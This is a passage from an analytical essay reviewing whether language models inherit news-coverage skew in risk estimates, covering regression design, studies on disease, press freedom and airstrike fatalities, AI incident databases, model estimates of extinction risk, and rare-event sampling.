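Definitions can cause larger errors. In several tables from the 1970s studies, the entry for "stomach cancer" lists about 95,000 deaths a year, but that figure covers all cancers of the digestive system, including the oesophagus and intestines. A tester who copied the label and asked a model about stomach cancer would conclude that the model greatly underestimated the risk. A search for "stomach cancer" would also miss articles about the other cancers, so coverage would look too low and the model would seem to have inherited its underestimate from that low coverage.

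Severity is harder to separate from coverage. Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, found that the news favours accidents that kill five or more people at once. Of the seven causes of death that Lichtenstein and colleagues found most likely to kill several people in one incident, six were among the ten that people most overestimated. A model trained to be cautious might raise its estimates for catastrophic harms even if news coverage had no effect on them. Testers can add a measure of severity, such as deaths per incident, to the regression, but this works only if some severe risks get little coverage and some mild ones get a lot. Comparing the same kind of accident in countries with very different amounts of news coverage would also help.

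The last mistake to avoid is using too few risks. With the 17 causes above, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about 0.04 to 0.32, so the effect could be negligible or substantial. Detecting a *b* of 0.1 reliably would take around 60 risks if the model's estimates scattered around the fitted line as little as those averages over about 70 people. If they typically scattered by a factor of three, it would take around 350. Asking about the same 17 risks a thousand times would not solve this, nor would adding overlapping categories such as "car accidents" and "all accidents".

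### What would count against inheritance

*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) shows what a negative result can look like in people. It reanalysed the original American data together with a German and a Swiss study of mostly the same causes of death, and ranked the causes by true frequency, media coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, dramatic causes ranked higher in media coverage than in true frequency, but only the American participants' estimates also ranked them too high. Across the three studies combined, the data were about seven times as likely if people's errors had nothing to do with how dramatic a cause was.

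The result is not decisive, because ranks don't reflect the size of an error, as Pachur notes, and the German study had only 45 participants. But it shows that a large skew in media coverage doesn't have to produce the same skew in its readers. People's estimates followed the number of deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage. A language model can't recall deaths among people it knows, so it would need a different corrective, such as published statistics.

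The clearest evidence that a model has not inherited the distortion would be a *b* close to zero with a narrow confidence interval. A wide interval around zero would mean only that the test was too small. Testers should decide in advance how close to zero *b* must be. If *b* were 0.05, a risk with 100 times the coverage would get an estimate only 26% higher, which hardly matters when most estimates are off by far more. The interval should stay below the chosen limit for rates the model has not memorised, and the test should include both neglected and famous risks.

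A positive *b* could also have another cause. Inheritance would seem unlikely if *b* fell to zero once the regression included severity, or if *b* were just as large when the prompt stated the true rate. A low *g* with *b* near zero would show that the model was inaccurate, but not that selective reporting was the cause.

### Changing the training text

Even a large and precise *b* establishes only a correlation. To show that coverage causes the errors, researchers would have to change the coverage and see whether the estimates change too.

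1. Choose a few hundred risks and randomly assign half of them to receive extra coverage.
2. Make two copies of a training corpus. In one, add stories of real cases of the chosen risks until each has ten times as much coverage as before. In the other, add the same amount of unrelated text.
3. Leave every published rate and table unchanged in both copies.
4. Train a model on each copy with the same recipe, and ask both for the same estimates.
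5. Compare how much the estimates differ for the chosen risks and for the rest.

Random assignment would make the two groups of risks about equally severe and frightening, which regression cannot guarantee. If *b* were 0.35 and causal, ten times as much coverage should make the estimates about 2.2 times as high. If the two models gave the same estimates, the original correlation would need another explanation.

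This experiment is practical for small models because *The COUNT* trained its models with an openly published recipe that other researchers could run on altered text. A small model may learn too little about risks to give sensible numbers, so researchers would want to repeat the experiment at several model sizes. Invented diseases would make the test cleaner, because the researchers would control all the training text about them, including whether it gave the true rate.

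Following one existing model through its training would be cheaper than an experiment because it would not require training a new model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that counts terms in each batch of text used to train OLMo models. Researchers could use it to see whether a model's estimate for a risk rises after the model is trained on an unusual number of stories about that risk. The evidence would be weaker than an experiment's, since the same batches might also contain new statistics.

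## What existing studies of models show

Language models make many errors about how often things happen, and some of those errors go in the direction expected from selective reporting. But none of the studies in this section shows that selective reporting is the cause. That would require a regression like the one in the previous section, using a model's estimate, the true rate and the amount of coverage for the same set of risks. Most of these studies lack one of the three measures. A few have all three but compare only two at a time.

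### Early models and rare events

The oldest of these experiments, by Shwartz and Choi, is now mainly of historical interest. They listed actions and events in people's lives, from blinking to being murdered, and used American statistics to work out how often each happens in a lifetime. They compared these frequencies with Google's counts of the verbs that follow "person is", and with the scores three models gave the same verbs when completing phrases such as "The person is". They measured the differences using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions match and increases as they differ more.

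The word counts had a divergence of 2.94 from reality. RoBERTa was slightly worse at 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 were clearly worse, both at 3.77. The models were more accurate than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate on others, such as breathing. They also overestimated the frequency of dying even more than the word counts did.

The evidence that the models amplified a bias in their training text is indirect, because the word counts came from Google's collection rather than from that text. BERT was trained largely on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, so it could have reproduced Wikipedia's proportions perfectly and still have seemed to exaggerate death. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, came closer to the counts but overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. Each model's errors thus resembled its own training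 text, as they would if the models had reproduced that text's bias without amplifying it.

The scores are also a crude measure of what a model has learned about frequency. For example, GPT-2's top completion of "The person is" was "let", which is not a plausible estimate of what people most often do.

Shwartz and Choi also collected longer continuations, which are easier to interpret. They had models continue "The man received a parking ticket. As a result," using a method that searches for the most probable wording. In the original GPT's continuation, the man pays for the ticket, while in those from the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, he is arrested. A handful of examples can't show how often this happens, but over-reporting should appear in this kind of output, since few people write stories about paying a parking fine.

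In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five base models, from BERT to the more recent MPT, on pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event (a teacher buying a laptop) than to an impossible one (a laptop buying a teacher). They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was much more likely (a nanny tutoring a boy rather than a boy tutoring a nanny).

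Risk estimates depend on the harder of these two distinctions, between likely and unlikely events, because any event whose risk is worth estimating is possible. Both sentences in such a pair contain the same words, so a model can't choose correctly just because "nanny" is a common word. But the "likely" event was the one that seemed more plausible, and nobody counted how often boys tutor nannies or how often people write about it. The study therefore shows that these models were weak at judging likelihood, but not why.

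### Diseases in a model's own training text

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing inheritance, because they searched the text that some of the models they studied had learned from. That text was the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte collection of English and the only training data for two families of models, Pythia and Mamba.

The study ranked demographic groups within each disease in three ways.

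1. **By the text.** The researchers counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories. "Near" meant within a window of 50 to 250 tokens.
2. **By the model.** They wrote ten sentence templates, each stating that a disease was common in some group. One was of the form "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". The more probable a model found the sentences for a group, the higher that group ranked.
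3. **By official figures.** Only 15 of the 89 diseases had prevalence data readily available from a national health survey. For over two-thirds of the diseases, published figures were too inconsistent to use.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five groups make ten pairs, so rankings that agree on six pairs and disagree on four have a tau of 0.2. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

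The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence, which supports the abstract's claim of "substantial misalignment" between models and reality. The results give much weaker support to the abstract's warning of a pronounced risk that bias will spread from the training data, and to the introduction's claim that differences in the text align with the models' scores whatever the model's size. Agreement between the models' rankings and the Pile's was often poor, and it fell as the models got larger. Larger models predict text better, so if they were simply copying how often a disease and a group appear together, agreement should have risen with size.

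The poor match with reality is also hard to interpret because the template quoted above concerns the share of patients who belong to a group, while the official figures give the share of a group who have the disease. White people make up about 58% of Americans and Black people about 12%. Suppose a disease affects 10% of White and 20% of Black Americans. Out of every 1,000 Americans, 58 are then White patients and 24 are Black patients. The official figures rank Black Americans first, but a model with perfect knowledge would complete "patients are usually" with "White" and be marked wrong on this pair.

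Sentence scores also depend on how common a group's name is. "Pacific Islander" is a rare phrase, so a model may give it a low score for every disease. A better method, as in disproportionality analysis, would compare a group's score for one disease with its scores for the other 88.

The text counts are also flawed because "white" often appears near the names of blood diseases in references to white blood cells. The researchers tried software that could distinguish such uses from others, but it was too slow for a collection of this size.

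Because of these problems, the study is weak evidence both for and against inheritance. Noise in both rankings could hide a real link between text and model. The study also did not include prompts asking for a rate, so a model that scores badly on these sentences might still give the right prevalence when asked.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar count for 18 diseases in RedPajama, a collection built to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model. Of the words for racial or ethnic groups that appeared near a disease name, 46% referred to Black people. The researchers compared the text with real disease frequencies and with the patients GPT-4 had invented when other researchers asked it to describe a typical case. Black patients were over-represented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B, and GPT-4 exaggerated their share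 further.

In that case the model seems to have inherited the text's distortion and amplified it, but other results do not fit this pattern. The text under-represented Hispanic people in discussions of tuberculosis, yet GPT-4 over-represented them among its invented patients. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed on whether the frequency of mentions is the main influence on a model's output. They suggest that a model may also learn to link a group with an illness indirectly, for example by connecting the group with poverty and poverty with illness.

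The amplification may also come from the task. When a model invents a single patient, the best choice is always the most likely group, so a group that is only slightly more common than the others in the text could appear in nearly every output. Asking the model to state a percentage for each group would have avoided this.

Coverage can also make models more accurate. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models handled clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in major training collections. They also found that a noticeable share of documents supported disputed medical claims, which models could then repeat. So models may estimate a heavily covered risk more accurately than an obscure one if the coverage includes good figures, or less accurately if it repeats a mistake.

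### Press freedom in 180 countries

The remaining studies compare released models with outside figures and mostly do not examine training text. Loaiza and colleagues found the largest consistent error, in a study of press freedom. For each of 180 countries, they asked six models the 117 questions from an expert survey and converted the answers into a score from 1 to 100 (most free).

According to the abstract, individual models rated between 71% and 93% of countries as less free than the experts did. But the results section gives 97% for ChatGPT and 96% for Gemini, so the range should be 71% to 97%. The table below combines these percentages with the study's regression results. Its last column is calculated from the fitted lines.

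| Model | Countries rated less free | Average gap, in points | Change in gap per 10 points of expert score | Expert score at which the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | −16.8 | −1.9 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96% | −16.8 | −3.3 | 5 |
| Falcon 180B | 89% | −16.6 | −6.7 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93% | −16.0 | −3.6 | 12 |
| Mistral Large | 87% | −11.9 | −3.2 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 | −1.8 | 25 |

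The gap between the model's ratings and the expert scores grows with press freedom for every model. The line fitted to Qwen's ratings is about 6 points too low for a country with an expert score of 30, and about 24 points too low for a country with a score of 80. Loaiza and colleagues suspect the cause is the criticism that free countries publish about themselves.

Flattening scores towards the average would produce the same slope, but the errors would then cross zero near the average country, and the least free countries would get scores that were too high. The published results imply that the average expert score was about 56, but the error lines cross zero at expert scores between 5 and 31, except for GPT-4's, which never does. Flattening can therefore explain the slopes but not why the models also rated the average country 6 to 17 points too low.

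Errors in the expert scores could also create some of the slope, because the gap is calculated from those scores. If a fifth of the variation in expert scores were error, a model that got every country right would have a slope of −2 points per 10. That is about the slope for GPT-4 and DeepSeek, but far too small to explain Falcon's.

The overall lowering is consistent with text everywhere dwelling on threats to journalists. It could also come from how models answer survey questions, for instance if they tend to agree that a problem exists. Loaiza and colleagues reordered the answer options for 22 countries and found no significant change, but they did not try different wordings.

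The coverage explanation does not easily account for how models rated the United States. GPT-4 rated it about 8 points higher than its errors for other countries would predict, and Gemini about 9.5 points higher. The United States probably produces more English-language criticism of its own press than any other country, so a model that copied that criticism should have rated it especially low. The researchers suggest that both the training data and post-training may favour a model's home country. If so, post-training may outweigh a skew in the text.

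A direct test would compare countries with the same expert score but different amounts of published criticism. For example, it could compare New Zealand with a much larger country that has equal press freedom but far more articles about its press. The study didn't count articles, so it can't make this comparison.

### Deaths in airstrikes

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, held the true death toll fixed by asking about the same attacks in two languages. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. For each attack, they asked GPT-3.5 how many people had been killed, 50 times in each side's language.

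The estimates were on average 34% (±11 percentage points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% (±12 percentage points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. These averages exclude answers that denied the attack had happened or described a different one, which were more common in the attacker's language. A rerun with GPT-4 on ten attacks from each conflict showed the same pattern.

The amount of text in each language probably doesn't explain the difference. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew and Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, yet the difference was in the same direction in both conflicts.

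For these attacks, GPT-3.5 did not copy its high death tolls in Arabic, the victims' language, from exaggerated news reports. The researchers read Arabic news from the day of each attack and the three days after it. The death tolls in the news matched those in the database, which relies largely on international reporting, and GPT-3.5's Arabic figures were much higher than both.

Steinert and Kazenwadel think GPT-3.5 could not match an attack to its own death toll, and instead gave a figure from a more famous attack or a running total for the whole conflict. Some answers fit this explanation well. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, GPT-3.5 often described 13 Turks found dead in a cave, but these were captives killed by the Kurdish militant group PKK in 2021.

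This substitution can inflate estimates even when every article is accurate. Suppose nine airstrikes kill 2 people each and get one article each, while a tenth kills 50 and gets 50 articles. The average airstrike kills 6.8 people, but the average article reports about 43 deaths. A model that relied only on the average death toll in articles would overestimate deaths per airstrike by a factor of about six.

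That would be a more limited form of inherited reporting bias than copying the news, because the skew would affect a model's estimate only when it couldn't recall the specific fact. The study doesn't prove this mechanism, because the researchers did not check systematically whether the wrong figures belonged to famous attacks. They also lacked a news archive in Hebrew or Kurdish, and found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish attacks, so they could not calculate how much the estimates changed with coverage.

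Comparing answers across languages doesn't isolate the effect of news coverage, because GPT-3.5 may be less accurate in Kurdish than in Turkish for other reasons. A cleaner test would be to ask in one language about pairs of attacks with equal death tolls, one famous and one obscure.

### Disease rates and other statistics

If models rely on coverage when they don't know a figure, their errors should be largest for obscure subjects. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, provide some evidence about which figures models know. In late 2023, they asked three chatbots 21 questions, twice each, about US rates of hypertension, diabetes, laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. They counted an answer as accurate if it was within 10% of the best published figure.

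| Chatbot | All questions | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| Google Bard | 50% | 64% | 35% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 45% | 73% | 15% |

All three chatbots did worse on the rare diseases, although for ChatGPT-4 and Bard the difference could be due to chance. Refusals explain some of the low scores, since 38% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies did not answer the question and counted against it.

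An answer that is twice the true rate gets the same accuracy score as one that is half the true rate, so the score can't show whether models overestimate the rates of rare diseases. It also can't separate the effects of rarity and coverage, because people write less about most rare diseases. Comparing ALS with laryngeal cancer would help a little, because both are rare but ALS is much better known. But with only one disease of each kind, any difference could have many other causes.

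The *OpenEstimate* benchmark records whether models' estimates are too high or too low. Its statistics cover salaries, company funding, and health measurements such as cholesterol. If the models' ranges of plausible values were well calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. For every model family, more than a quarter did, so the models tended to guess too high.

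These overestimates can't simply come from text that over-reports failure, because a high salary or a large investment is a success. Reporting bias might still contribute, since journalists write more about companies that raise $100 million than about those that raise $100,000. But nobody measured coverage for these statistics, and since the models overestimated in all three fields, the cause could equally be a general bias unrelated to coverage.

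The benchmark also shows that a model can beat a simple baseline on most questions and still make larger errors on average. For the health statistics, o4-mini's best guess beat an estimate from five randomly sampled people 74% of the time. For salaries, it beat an estimate from five sampled job postings only 37% of the time. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-sample estimates, because the models occasionally missed by a lot. A test of inherited skew should therefore report the size of errors as well as the share of correct answers. A model that is accurate about nine risks but wrong by a factor of 100 about a tenth could mislead people, especially if that tenth risk is in the news.

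### Why a vivid example in the prompt tests something else

Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event more common because examples of it come easily to mind. Psychologists have long used it to explain why people overestimate dramatic causes of death. The usual tests of this bias in language models do not show whether models inherit distorted risk estimates from text, because the test design removes that error.

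Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models and found every bias in at least some of them. In each test, a model answers two versions of a question that differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. In the second version, it must first answer whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. If the share it then chooses is closer to 87% than in the first version, the model has shown anchoring, which means being pulled towards an irrelevant number.

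*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to three models and defined bias as the difference between the two answers. On tests of judgment like the one above, the two answers differed by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points.

A test of availability bias on this plan might ask how often an operation fails, and then ask again after a story about a patient who died. Let *r* be the true rate, *s* the model's existing error from training and *v* the effect of the story, with both effects measured on a log scale. The test then calculates

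$$\log\frac{\text{estimate with the story}}{\text{estimate without it}}=(\log r+s+v)-(\log r+s)=v$$

The error from training, *s*, cancels out because it is in both answers. Suppose the operation fails 1% of the time. A model that estimates 34% both with and without the story gets a perfect score, even though it has exactly the distortion that the hospital accounts in the first section would produce, but a model that correctly estimates 1% before the story and 2% after it fails the test.

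The model's answer without the story would be useful if testers compared it with a true rate, but many of these tests have no true rate. For example, there is no correct share of an imaginary company's budget to spend on a promotion. Many of the tests also use a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so risks of 1% and 0.001% both round to 0%.

These tests still matter for a model that searches the web, because the search can put vivid news stories into the prompt. Even if the model learned accurate rates in training, it could overestimate a risk after reading those stories.

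### What the study designs can separate

The table shows what each study varied, what it held constant, and whether its design could separate the effect of coverage from that of the true rate.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Coverage separated from the true rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and Choi | The action | The sentence openings | No: they compared word counts and models with reality separately |
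| Kauf and colleagues | The event described | The words, in two of the three sets of sentences | No: they measured neither |
| Chen and colleagues | Disease, group and model | The sentence templates | No: they compared the three rankings in pairs |
| Hansen and colleagues | Disease and group | The request for a typical case | No: they compared text, model and reality side by side |
| Loaiza and colleagues | The country | The survey questions | No: they did not measure coverage |
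| Steinert and Kazenwadel | The language of the question | The attack, and so the true death toll | Partly: they fixed the true figure but lacked news in two of the four languages |
| Zhu and colleagues | Disease, period and subgroup | The country | No: they did not measure coverage |
| *OpenEstimate* | The statistic | The instructions | No: it did not measure coverage |
| Malberg and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | The trigger in the prompt | The rest of the question | No: an error from training cancels out |

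The forecasting study of 22 countries described in the first section did measure news coverage, but sharp rises in deaths were about six times as common in the least covered countries as in the most covered. If a model answered "yes" more often for the least covered countries, the cause could therefore be the higher true rate, the lack of news, or both.

None of these studies compares models' estimates for risks that have the same true rate but different amounts of coverage, with that coverage measured in the models' own training text. The newest models tested, such as o4-mini, date from the first half of 2025, which is old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may have memorised more of the published rates, which would limit any skew they inherit on well-documented risks, but we can't tell from these studies whether they have.

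A first attempt could use the disease counts and model scores that Chen and colleagues have published. Official prevalence figures are available for 15 diseases in five or six racial or ethnic groups each, which gives 75 to 90 combinations of disease and group. A researcher could fit one regression to all of them, with the text counts and the official figures as competing explanations of the models' scores, and adjust for how common each group's name is.

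The result would be rough because groups and diseases overlap and sentence scores don't estimate rates. A better test would put the same questions to an open model such as OLMo, ask for the number of cases per 100,000 people in each group, and count coverage in OLMo's own training text. The test would also need subgroups with no published rate, because the official figures for these 15 diseases are public.

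## Risks from AI, where the true rate is often unknown

Testing whether a model's errors follow news coverage requires knowing the true rate of each risk, and for most risks from AI nobody knows it. Databases of AI failures draw mainly on the news, so their counts already contain the skew being tested for. Developers rarely publish how often people use their systems, so there is usually no total to divide the counts by. Some of the most widely discussed harms, such as human extinction, have never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

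### How incident databases gather cases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers, most of whom send in news articles they happen to have read. Human editors then group the articles by event. When the paper was written, the AIID had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

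The other database is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking service. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly have led to harm). The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may enter the database as a new event.

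Counting entries can therefore be very misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID had 12 matches, but two of them summarised large numbers of conversations, so the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

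Before an event reaches a database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and disclose it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition. Small differences at each of these six stages multiply into a large difference overall. If a robotaxi crash had a 90% chance of passing each stage, it would reach the database 53% of the time. An unfair credit score with a 50% chance at each stage would reach it 1.6% of the time, so the crash would be 34 times as likely to appear.

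Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suspect that the databases over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). They expect the databases to under-report problems that companies find in their own tests and AI use that students and employees hide. Among their 499 incidents, malicious use played a part in 198 and invented facts in 56, although ordinary users almost certainly encounter invented facts far more often.

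*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which uses 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Editors try to correct this, but their searches create new patterns. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching Balkan news for incidents the AIID had missed and reports that the next batch of additions included a cluster from Kosovo. A chart of new entries by country would show a jump in Kosovo even if AI had become no more harmful there.

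### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

Recorded incidents can increase because AI does more harm per use, because people use it more, or because journalists cover it more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that individual failures may also get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD says that incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower that share without making any product safer, so it doesn't measure the failure rate either.

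Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in the chatbot example. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It had also published data on how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots in the United States.

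| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Someone who looked only at the database would think the danger had grown sixfold, when the estimated risk per conversation had fallen by almost half. These estimates are rough because OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen to be challenging, so the harmful shares are probably too high for typical ones, and because other chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. After allowing for errors in their inputs, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

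Self-driving cars allow a better check because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the total miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's incidents month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. It also used each source to sort the months into phases such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

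The comparison probably makes the AIID look worse than it is. It never had more than four incidents in a month, so chance had a large effect, and its cases appear to include some from outside California. But the mileage data show what the news-based record lacks. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of AIID incidents per month was flat, while the number per million miles seemed to fall. (The fall was small enough to be due to chance.)

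### Which AI risks the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms described in 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries. About 40% of the articles described at least one harm. The share of AI uses that cause harm is surely far lower, which suggests that the news over-reports AI failures. The comparison is loose because many of the articles discuss possible harms or AI in general, not a particular use.

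The harms that articles described varied by country. Among articles that described a harm, 45% in South Africa covered social, economic or environmental damage, compared with 25% in Israel. Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors appeared in 39% of the Australian articles and 31% of the American ones. Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions got little coverage in any country, at about 9% overall.

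In the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets, but the two groups often covered different problems. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour. On AI safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on catastrophes such as human extinction, and left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable systems and weak safeguards.

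The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, and fewer than 500 of the American articles came from right-wing outlets. The exact percentages may not hold for the news as a whole. But if models do copy news coverage, their estimates of AI risk could depend on which countries and outlets the articles in their training data came from.

Other kinds of text emphasize different risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that developers' notes on their own models mostly discuss technical problems such as bias, while researchers write more about effects on society. Both groups write little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the AIID.

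### Estimates of extinction risk from 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered it. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked every model five times at each available reasoning setting, without web access, and averaged the answers.

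| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Averaging five answers makes the models look more uniform than they are, but it explains little of why their estimates vary less than the researchers'. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, only a quarter of the researchers'.

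More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens gave an estimate of 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16.

**Release date.** Newer models' estimates were no higher or lower than older models', but they were closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. The top of the newer models' 90% range was also higher.

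**Reasoning.** The amount of reasoning barely changed the estimate. Compared with the medium setting, the top of the range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower without reasoning.

Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. At the default setting, 88% of answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

### Where the 10% could come from

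Models may be repeating published estimates. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. The 18% comes from a word search, so it includes explanations that mention only disagreement among experts and misses any that repeat a survey result without attributing it.

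The models' number is also consistent with copying. It lies between the researchers' median and mean, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that industry leaders have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25%. But people have published so many estimates that almost any answer between 5% and 25% would match one of them. Copying also doesn't explain why the models agree so closely, since a model that gave each answer as often as the researchers did would sometimes give 0% and sometimes 70%.

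Post-training could explain the agreement. It can push a model towards the most typical answer, and developers may reward measured responses on disputed subjects. A risk of 10% sounds neither alarmist nor dismissive, and models often give round numbers like it. Kauk tested only models meant for chat, instructions or reasoning, so the study can't show what the same models would have answered before post-training.

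A third possibility is that the estimates are partly informed judgments. Kauk notes that models can predict some of their own behaviour and, to a degree, which questions they will answer correctly. If this ability improves with general capability, it might explain why more expensive models give higher risk estimates. However, a model released in late 2026 is generally far more capable than one that cost the same in 2024, and newer models did not give higher estimates once Kauk adjusted for price. Expensive models may instead retain more of what people have written about AI risk. Even a model that could judge its own abilities would have only part of the answer, because the risk also depends on future systems and on what people do about them.

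The agreement between models is not evidence that 10% is accurate. Models learn from much of the same text, so they can share the same errors, as the students and League members did when they misjudged causes of death in the 1970s. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* models is as informative as this many independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

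With a correlation of 0.9, 241 models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the true risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there are no historical data on AI catastrophes and no standard method for estimating their probability. So the 10% could be much too high or much too low, and we can't use the usual test for inherited skew to find out which.

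### Withholding the published estimates

Researchers could still find out where a model's estimate comes from. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when their training text contains no published ones. That would mean training two models the same way, one on ordinary text and one on text without surveys, forecasts or quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe, then asking both the same question.

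If the second model's answers moved well away from 10% or became much more scattered, published estimates would be an important source of the number. If the answers stayed near 10%, copying published estimates could not be the main explanation. That result would not be evidence of informed judgment, because the training text would still contain arguments and frightening stories about AI, and post-training could still favour a moderate answer. Testing both models before and after post-training would help separate its effect from that of the text.

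The filter would have to catch estimates written in words, such as "a one in ten chance", as well as percentages. It would also have to cover post-training examples, since some may come from older models that already answer 10%.

### Failures with a measurable rate

Researchers can measure the rate of some AI failures. For example, they can run the same query many times and count how often the model gives a harmful response. They know the denominator because they choose the number of attempts.

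Even very rare failures matter at scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Ordinary testing would probably miss it. If a response is harmful once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 500 attempts has a 95% chance of producing no harmful response.

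Importance sampling gets around this by using an altered model that produces harmful responses more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful responses in 500 attempts, and each of them was 1,000 times as likely as it would have been from the original model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a response, which gives a rate of 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the estimate is

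$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to response *x*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

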